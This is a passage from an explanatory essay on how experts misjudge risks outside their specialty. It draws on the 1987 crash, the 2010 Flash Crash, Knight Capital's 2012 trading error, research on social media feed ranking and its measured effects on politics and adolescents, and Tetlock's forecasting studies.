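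The product also cut across banks' usual specialisms. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, recalls running programs at Morgan Stanley for companies including Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. He worked in the bond division, sold a stock-market product to the investment bankers' clients and managed the programs for the asset management arm. These parts of the firm usually had little to do with each other.

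Clients may have trusted the strategy more than its inventors did. The investment manager Bruce Jacobs, who had steered the insurance company Prudential away from the strategy, later argued that Leland and Rubinstein's firm had oversold the protection. Martin Fridson, who reviewed Jacobs's book, objected that this argument relied on selected quotations. The Task Force found that pension managers who bought portfolio insurance typically put more of their funds into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

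### October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets had expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening share prices had dropped about 10 per cent.

The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. A typical model required selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall, much like the simplified fund, which sells 12 of its original 60. Even on the lower estimate, the insurers should have sold $12 billion by Friday, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, an adviser told one client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

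Other traders knew roughly how the models behaved and could see that the insurers had fallen behind, so they could predict more selling. Some sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back later at a lower price. Following a mechanical rule can lose money when rivals can predict the next trade, even if the rule is safe when nobody else is paying attention.

Most insurers sold index futures rather than the shares themselves. The value of these contracts follows a whole basket of shares, and they are quicker and cheaper to trade. When futures become cheaper than the shares they represent, traders called index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which normally brings the two prices back together. Their trades carried the insurers' selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

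On Monday 19 October three insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares. Insurers also sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40 per cent of that day's futures trading excluding market makers. One institution sent 13 waves of share sales to the stock exchange, each worth nearly $100 million. The exchange's specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trade orderly, began the day with at most $3 billion to buy shares.

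After about two in the afternoon, delays in the exchange's order system led many arbitrageurs to stop. Futures then fell far below the value of the shares and finished the day down 29 per cent, while the Dow fell almost 23 per cent. Insurers whose clients allowed them to trade only futures had to accept those prices or stop selling. That day, insurers sold only a small fraction of what their models required. The Task Force wrote that investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", meaning the market had seemed able to absorb far more selling than it could.

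Rubinstein reported that most insured portfolios stayed above their minimum returns but many did worse than expected. He thought the size of a fund's hedge before the crash mattered more than how much it traded during the crash. Funds that had sold much of their exposure beforehand probably did better, because they depended less on finding buyers that day.

### How much of the crash the insurers caused

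The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures markets, rejected the theory that portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a spiral. It argued that the theory could explain at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices, and that the general fall had caused this realignment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, concluded that strategies using futures had been a significant factor in making the decline faster and worse. Each agency placed less blame on the market it supervised.

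Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, also doubted the simple story that portfolio insurance caused the crash, because people had sold into falling markets long before anyone had a formula for it. In his survey after the crash, 10.2 per cent of institutional investors said they had a policy of selling once losses reached a certain point, but only 5.5 per cent used portfolio insurance. About half had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before. Shiller thought this nervousness might explain both the crash and the popularity of the insurance. However, his survey counted investors rather than the money they traded, and a handful of portfolio insurers accounted for a great deal of the selling.

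Shares in London had fallen 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which also counts against blaming the insurers for everything. But later work suggests that the amount of selling mattered. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) used a general model of how far prices fall when someone sells a given quantity, and found that the 1987 drop was close to what it predicted. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash showed danger of ‘insured’ assets* (1997), saw some justification for the view that the insurers had overwhelmed the market makers. The insurers probably deepened a fall that would have happened anyway.

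For a single fund, portfolio insurance was a reasonable use of good theory. The error was assuming it would work equally well for everyone. A Brady task force staff member writes in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that Leland and Rubinstein's firm and its imitators "sold the idea to too many investors". The mistake is easier to understand because no single firm could see the total. But Grossman had explained that summer why the total mattered, and the insurers could have pooled their figures.

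### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Task Force had recommended circuit breakers, which are price limits and automatic trading halts. A halt of this kind ended the worst of the 2010 flash crash, which lasted minutes rather than days.

By 2010 computers were doing much of the buying and selling that dealers had once done by hand. High-frequency traders use programs that trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. On the afternoon of 6 May, when investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Daly identifies the seller in *The Telltale Trade* as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

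The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a joint inquiry with the SEC, gives the official account. The seller used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It started at 2.32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders and others bought at first, and arbitrageurs sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2.45 p.m. the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

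The seller's program tied its sales to trading volume, but high volume in this case did not mean high demand. Volume is usually a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, and tying sales to it is a natural way to hide a large order. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that the program's own sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster. High-frequency traders also seem to have bought and sold the same contracts among themselves many times, which would have raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers.

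Suppose the program sells 9% of trading volume and everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute, so it starts by selling 1,800 a minute. If fast traders then resell each of its contracts five times, every contract it sells adds six to the volume, and the program sells 0.54 more in response. Its sales settle at about 3,900 a minute, more than twice the original rate. If fast traders resell each contract eleven times, the program sells 1.08 more for every contract it sells, and its sales keep speeding up until the order is finished or someone halts trading.

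At 2.45 and 28 seconds the Chicago exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a chain of automatic orders threatened to push the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Like the interlocks on radiation machines, the halt worked before anyone knew what was wrong. But it covered only the E-mini, and between 2.40 and 3.00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08.

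### What the fast traders did

For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had data that almost everyone else who argued about that afternoon lacked. It identified the accounts behind each E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. Of the more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders because these were very active, buying and selling all day while holding little. In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did about 34 per cent of all trading.

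The high-frequency traders did not change their habits when the price collapsed. Second by second, the relation between their trades and price movements was statistically much the same as on the previous days. Slower market makers, who also bought and sold throughout the day, did change their pattern. On all four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000 contracts. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

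These results suggest that fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, though they don't show that the traders were harmless. Selling quickly to keep a small inventory protects the firm and causes little trouble on a calm day, but on 6 May it added sales when the market was already under pressure. Because such days were rare, the programs' designers had much less feedback on how the whole market would behave than on their own profits and losses.

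The official account also has critics. The data company Nanex, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, argued that the big seller never placed orders that would trade immediately, so it could not have pushed the price down as the report described. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied that seller's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argued that the normal link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Other researchers found signs of trouble in the order flow hours earlier. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit. That seems right, since the order was so damaging partly because of the state of the market it entered.

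The sellers and their software suppliers were in a sense experts from a neighbouring field, since they knew how to break up a large order but had to guess how other programs would respond. Their rule would have been safer with a limit on price or on how fast it could sell. A designer can set such a limit without predicting what other programs will do.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The failure had much more in common with Ariane 5 than with the Flash Crash, with which people often list it. In both Knight's case and Ariane 5's, one organisation's software contained old code that no longer suited the conditions it ran in.

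The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the error back to 2003. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

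In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copying the new code to Knight's eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting and started Power Peg. The count no longer reached this old function, so it kept sending orders after the customer orders had been filled. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

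From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have served as a warning, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened, engineers tried to fix the problem by going back to the last version that worked, which is normally a good habit. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but the old code was safe only with the old setting, so this started Power Peg on those servers too.

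Knight also had no controls that would have limited the damage. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading. The main monitoring tool didn't show the limits and relied on someone noticing the problem. In 2011 Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls with business and technical staff and decided that the controls satisfied the SEC's rules. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but didn't ask what would happen if the program that sent out orders went wrong.

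Knight's engineers were specialists in the software that failed, so this wasn't mainly a case of judgement by experts from a neighbouring field. The compliance staff were closer to that position, because they knew the regulations but had to judge a technical risk. The firm had also learned little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live trading system. It then changed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders.

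Knight's mistake did affect other people. In 37 stocks, the firm accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. But its loss didn't depend on how other firms' programs reacted, and a second person checking the eighth server could have prevented it. In 1987 and 2010, by contrast, inspecting a single firm's code would not have revealed the danger, because the danger depended on what the other firms were running.

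According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The SEC (2013) said the fine was its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule requires limits that automatically block orders, the closest equivalent in trading to a physical interlock.

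### Whether fast trading made markets steadily less stable

The Flash Crash also led people to overstate the role of high-frequency traders. Daly writes that the general view at first was that they had started it, which the official inquiry contradicted. In May 2010 it was reasonable to suspect them, but not to accuse them confidently, because the exchange does not publish the names behind trades and outsiders could see only that prices had collapsed faster than any human dealer could trade.

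Some critics made a broader claim, that markets would become steadily more unstable as trading became faster. This doesn't follow from the fact that automated markets sometimes fail very quickly. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared five crashes and found some support for the claim. In two flash crashes, prices temporarily fell by more than their model predicted from the quantity sold, while in 1929 prices fell by less than it predicted. They suggest that rapid selling makes temporary price falls larger and that slower selling steadied prices in 1929. But five crashes over eight decades can't establish a trend, and the markets of 1929 differed in many other ways.

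Kirilenko and colleagues found a different cost. Over the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders normally accounted for about 34 per cent of the buying that accepted other traders' offers to sell. Just before the best available price rose, their share was almost 58 per cent. They were apparently buying from slower traders who hadn't yet changed their prices. Slower traders have good reason to complain about this, but taking a small profit from someone with an out-of-date price is different from destabilising the market.

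On 15 October 2014 the market for US government bonds, one of the busiest in the world, also had a flash event, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such episodes may be part of a "new normal". Occasional sudden breakdowns would justify automatic halts and better monitoring even if trading on ordinary days were as stable as ever.

More recent evidence comes from April 2025, when liquidity in the E-mini market declined. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* argues that the decline was more moderate when measured by the prices traders actually got. If traders replace their offers quickly enough, a large order can go through with little effect on the price even when few offers are waiting at any moment. CME runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, so it has an interest in reassuring people, and one difficult month can't settle the wider argument. Still, its point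 about measurement is fair, because counting the waiting orders would have exaggerated the trouble in April 2025 if fast traders were refilling them. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, the offers to buy ran out and nobody replaced them in time.

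## Social media, 2004 to 2026: platform engineers, critics and the evidence on harm

Trading firms could see their own losses within hours or days. The engineers who built social media feeds also got quick feedback, but only on what people did on the platform. Facebook began in 2004 as a website for Harvard students, and by 2018 critics were blaming it and its rivals for swinging elections, inciting ethnic violence and making teenagers depressed. People who ran the platforms dismissed some of these charges too confidently, while some critics, including people who had helped build the platforms, overstated the harm.

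### How engineers build and tune a feed

Early feeds showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. For each post a user might see, the software estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight that engineers set, and adds up the results. Posts with the highest totals appear first. The full formula often has hundreds of further terms, including scores for a post's quality.

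The order of posts in a feed depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted response. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose 20 per cent of users would like a holiday photograph and 0.2 per cent would reply to it, while 10 per cent would like a political insult and 1 per cent would reply. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photograph scores about 0.25 and the insult 0.37, so the insult ranks higher even though half as many people would like it.

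Engineers use A/B tests to help choose weights and other features. They give a random group of users a changed feed, leave another group with the old one and compare what the two groups do. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, who held a similar workshop, report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Tests to decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks.

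This works well for predicting how much people will use a platform. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spend substantially less time on the platforms.

### What the tests miss

Some effects take longer to appear than a test lasts. Facebook switched off several quality terms, including its penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group.

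Such reversals seem to be rare. Researchers at Netflix found that in 95 per cent of 200 tests, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. The specialists at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought the published literature overstates how common reversals are because they are more interesting. But they agreed that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, which is what much of the public argument is about.

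An engineer who could forecast next year's use perfectly would still learn little about harm to people outside the test. Suppose a new ranking rewards angry headlines, and newspapers respond by writing more of them. Users with the old feed see the angrier headlines too, so comparing the two groups can't measure the whole change. Neither group includes people who never use the platform but live with its effect on politics. Both groups also share the same national elections, so comparing them can't show whether the ranking changed a result.

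Platforms can ask users how they feel, but this takes far more effort than counting clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. An experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 157,000 for a difference of 0.01. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being, but few companies could run a survey that large.

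Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people value. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and compared the values expressed in the posts with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to the users' own (a correlation of −0.15). People may be replying to posts they object to, which the software then counts as interest, though the researchers haven't tested this directly. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, similarly wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

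Platform engineers therefore had the kind of feedback that trains good intuition about clicks, but almost none about elections or mental health.

### Zuckerberg on false news

In an interview two days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, Zuckerberg said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories on Facebook had influenced the election in any way (transcript in Poynter, 2016). He argued that such stories were a very small part of what people saw and that voters decide based on their own experience. He also asked why anyone would expect fake news on only one side.

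These reasons don't support such a firm denial. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the election, so even a small effect could have mattered. False stories on both sides would cancel out only if they were equally common and equally persuasive. Facebook could count how many people clicked on a story, but couldn't tell from that whether any of them changed their vote or stayed at home.

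Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'* (2017) quotes him the following September: "Calling that crazy was dismissive and I regret it." He still said that Facebook had affected the election far more in other ways, such as helping millions of people to vote. This is hard to reconcile with his original denial, because a company that believes it can get millions of people to vote has reason to think that what they see on its site can affect an election.

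Zuckerberg may still have been right that the effect was small. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites studies finding that political misinformation is a tiny part of social media. It also cites a survey that followed American adults in 2016 and found no clear link between Facebook use and false political beliefs. But Zuckerberg was wrong to be so confident, since he had no measurement that could justify it.

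It is also unclear how much the remark owed to an engineer's intuition. BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg’s "Dismissive" Election Comment Wasn't A Mistake* reports, citing people who were present, that the Facebook executive Elliot Schrage had tried out much the same line at a public relations event the day before. A company spokesperson replied that Schrage meant nobody could draw conclusions so soon, given how many things might have caused the result. Zuckerberg would have given a much better answer if he had said that.

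### Myanmar

From August 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a United Nations fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the country, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more cautious in its written findings, published in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018). It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. The mission also called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", according to Euronews (2018).

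The mission did not establish how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) notes that the mission's report describes decades of ethnic tension and systematic discrimination, and that the army spread hate speech. The mission called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

Facebook's precautions are easier to judge than its share of the blame. The Reuters reporter Steve Stecklow found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. A review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR concluded in November 2018 that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

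This was neglect more than dismissal. A hateful post that thousands of people share counts as a success in an engagement test, and growth in a new market looks like good news. People who could read the posts and knew the country's politics were best placed to see the danger, and some of them had been warning the company for years.

### Cambridge Analytica and the designers who became critics

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, held data from millions of Facebook profiles. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had collected the data through a quiz app that also took information about its users' friends. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the *Observer* that the firm had built models to target people's "inner demons". Alexander Nix, its chief executive,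 had boasted in 2016 of a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States. Both men presented the method as powerful, though Wylie was denouncing it and Nix was selling it.

In October 2020, the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament on the material her investigators had seized from Cambridge Analytica. They found that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and widely available technology. Some of its own staff had worried that its public claims went beyond what it could do. Apart from some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party, they found no involvement in the Brexit referendum. Kogan also said that his personality scores were inaccurate for individuals.

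Data was misused, and Denham's office had fined Facebook £500,000 over it. But many critics also treated Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch as evidence that it could control voters psychologically. Denham's findings show that this was an overstatement, although her investigators did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

Former insiders made broader claims. Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run user growth at Facebook, said in November 2017 that the feedback loops he had helped create were "destroying how society works". A month later he wrote that he believed Facebook was a force for good in the world. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) and elsewhere that apps exploit psychological weaknesses to hold people's attention, and that this seriously harms democracy and mental health.

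Harris and Palihapitiya know how designers keep people looking at a screen, and the platforms' own experiments confirm that ranking has that effect. Their old jobs gave them much less evidence about the health of democracies. On that subject they are adjacent experts, like Zuckerberg, because people learn much the same things from building a product whether or not they later regret it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, made a more useful contribution in 2021 by leaking internal research that outsiders could examine.

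### Measuring the filter bubble

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for an online world so personalized that people rarely see views unlike their own. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. News and politics each made up roughly 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

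These feeds favoured one side, but few excluded the other completely. In the 2016 interview Zuckerberg had also played down filter bubbles, arguing that almost everyone has some friends on the other side. The later measurements support his view of filter bubbles better than any evidence supports his remark about false news. They don't test his further claim that Facebook exposes people to more diverse views than television and newspapers once did.

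Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment on 23,377 volunteers. From late September to late December 2020, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

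### Changing the whole feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same project, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. They spent about 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the project but could not block the results and did not pay the academics.

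These studies are strong evidence against the idea that changing a feed will quickly make people less polarized, but weaker evidence about what the feeds had already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a trial in 2023 without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned X users to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views on policy and current events. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

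The researchers' plausible explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A trial that only turns an algorithm off could therefore miss a lasting effect. Even so, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

More targeted changes to feeds may affect partisan hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 users of X let a language model reorder their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that this measurably changed feelings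 towards the opposing party within days. The Meta trials reordered all kinds of posts, from holiday photographs to news, which might explain the different result, but the platform and the year were also different.

### Paying people to leave

In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid American users to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the midterm elections. The users ended up knowing less about the news, but were less polarized on political issues and slightly happier.

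The 2020 version was about twenty times larger. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone knew the study was about leaving. Afterwards the researchers asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

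The group that stayed off Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, and the corresponding Instagram group scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar trial in France in 2022. It also combines the Facebook studies and estimates an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations.

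An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments improve people's emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. But a small average change can matter in a large population. If emotional state follows a bell curve and 5 per cent of people fall below a threshold for serious distress, improving everyone by 0.06 would cut that share to about 4.4 per cent. In a country of 100 million people, about 600,000 fewer would be in serious distress.

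The participants spent most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, using other smartphone apps. The Instagram result therefore mainly compares Instagram with other apps, not with time offline.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that staying off the platforms had little or no effect on political views, opinions of the other party or beliefs about election fraud. Leaving Facebook did reduce people's knowledge of general news and may have reduced their belief in online misinformation.

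### Why one person leaving differs from everyone leaving

A trial that randomly assigns individuals can show how people are affected when only their own feed changes, but not what would happen if everyone's did. Suppose a teenager who quits Instagram by herself feels one point worse because she misses her classmates' conversations. If the whole class quit, the conversations would move elsewhere and everyone might feel three points better. A trial of scattered individuals would find that quitting is harmful, even though a rule for the whole class would help. The trial could also mislead in the other direction, if quitting helps one person but a whole group that quit would lose a useful way to stay in touch.

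Studies of whole communities are scarcer. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that already had it with those that did not yet. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Their method includes the effect of having classmates on the platform, which the deactivation trials leave out. But Facebook had no news feed then, so the finding is little evidence about the effects of ranking, and the platform's effects may be quite different now.

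### The dispute over adolescents

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University known for his work on moral judgement, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. He relies on the timing of the rise in several countries, on surveys in which heavy users (especially girls) report worse mental health, and on experiments in which people felt better after cutting down. He also argues that children are trapped, because each needs to be online as long as the others are. He wants children kept off social media until they are 16.

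Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has long studied adolescents' mental health, rejected his causal claim in a review for *Nature*. She argued that studies mostly find no effects, or small and mixed ones, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or in different ways. She also named other possible causes of the rise, such as economic hardship and the opioid epidemic.

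Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had supplied some of the best-known evidence for the sceptics in 2019. They ran thousands of analyses on survey data from more than 350,000 adolescents, because researchers can analyse the same survey in many defensible ways. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that these figures combined social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls' social media use nearer 0.2.

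Suppose researchers divide girls into heavier and lighter users of social media, and into a happier and a less happy half. With a correlation of 0.06, about 53 per cent of the heavier users would be in the less happy half, compared with 47 per cent of the lighter users. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be 60 and 40 per cent. The larger gap would be a serious concern if social media caused it, but neither correlation can show whether it did.

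Averages may also hide effects at particular ages. In 2022 Orben and colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes newer research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access.

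The deactivation trials offer some support to both Haidt and the sceptics. Allcott and colleagues note that an index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the size of the effect they found from deactivating Instagram. That difference favours the sceptics, but the comparison is rough because the trial included only adults, tested five extra weeks off the platform and used a different index. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which fits Haidt's account, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

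Haidt is more certain than this evidence allows. His critics have a good case against a large average effect on individuals, but they can't rule out substantial harm to some young girls, or harm that works through a whole group of friends.

### A jury verdict and an age limit

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a case about one young user's addiction to social media. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. AM 620 WJDX's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) puts the damages at $6 million. Both companies appealed in July. The verdict concerns the companies' conduct and the harm to one person, so it can't settle how much social media contributes to depression among teenagers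 in general.

Australia's age limit could eventually provide better evidence because it applies to whole groups of friends at once. Since December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. By March, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to figures from the country's online safety regulator reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). But the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks.

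A separate study of 408 adolescents similarly found that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The researchers said the law's full impact might take years to emerge.

So far these figures cover use, not mental health, and use has fallen so little that any early benefit would be very hard to detect. If stopping improved a child's emotional state by 0.3 standard deviations, five times the Facebook effect in the 2020 trial, and only 4.4 per cent of children stopped, the average for all under-16s would rise by about 0.013 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need around 90,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting that rise. Surveys that find no improvement in the next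 year or two will therefore be poor evidence that social media is harmless.

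## How often experts are wrong outside their field: experiments, counts and the Y2K case

To measure how often experts are wrong outside their field, researchers have to collect judgements before anyone knows the outcome, because they can't work out the rate from famous misjudgements such as Norton's. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this during the Cold War, after hearing renowned experts on the Soviet Union make confident predictions that contradicted one another.

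### Tetlock's political forecasters

*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that Tetlock's study ran for 20 years and gathered 82,361 probability estimates. The 284 experts who made them were well educated and had worked in their specialties for over 12 years on average. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as an economy growing by less than 1.75 per cent, by more than 3.25 per cent or by something in between. On average, each expert made about 290 estimates, three for each of nearly a hundred questions.

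Numbers like these let a researcher measure calibration, which is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often the expert is right. If an expert gives eight points out of ten to each of 50 outcomes, about 40 of them should happen. If only 30 do, the expert is overconfident. A useful forecaster must be well calibrated and also give more points to the outcomes that happen than to the others. Someone who knows nothing and always splits the points equally among three possible outcomes will be well calibrated, because one in three does happen, but those forecasts don't help anyone judge which outcome is more likely.

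The experts generally did badly, and *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that their specialty and years of experience made no difference. Bakadesuyo's *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012), which draws on a popular book, claims that they did better outside their own area. Both accounts support the safer conclusion that specialists had no advantage in their own area.

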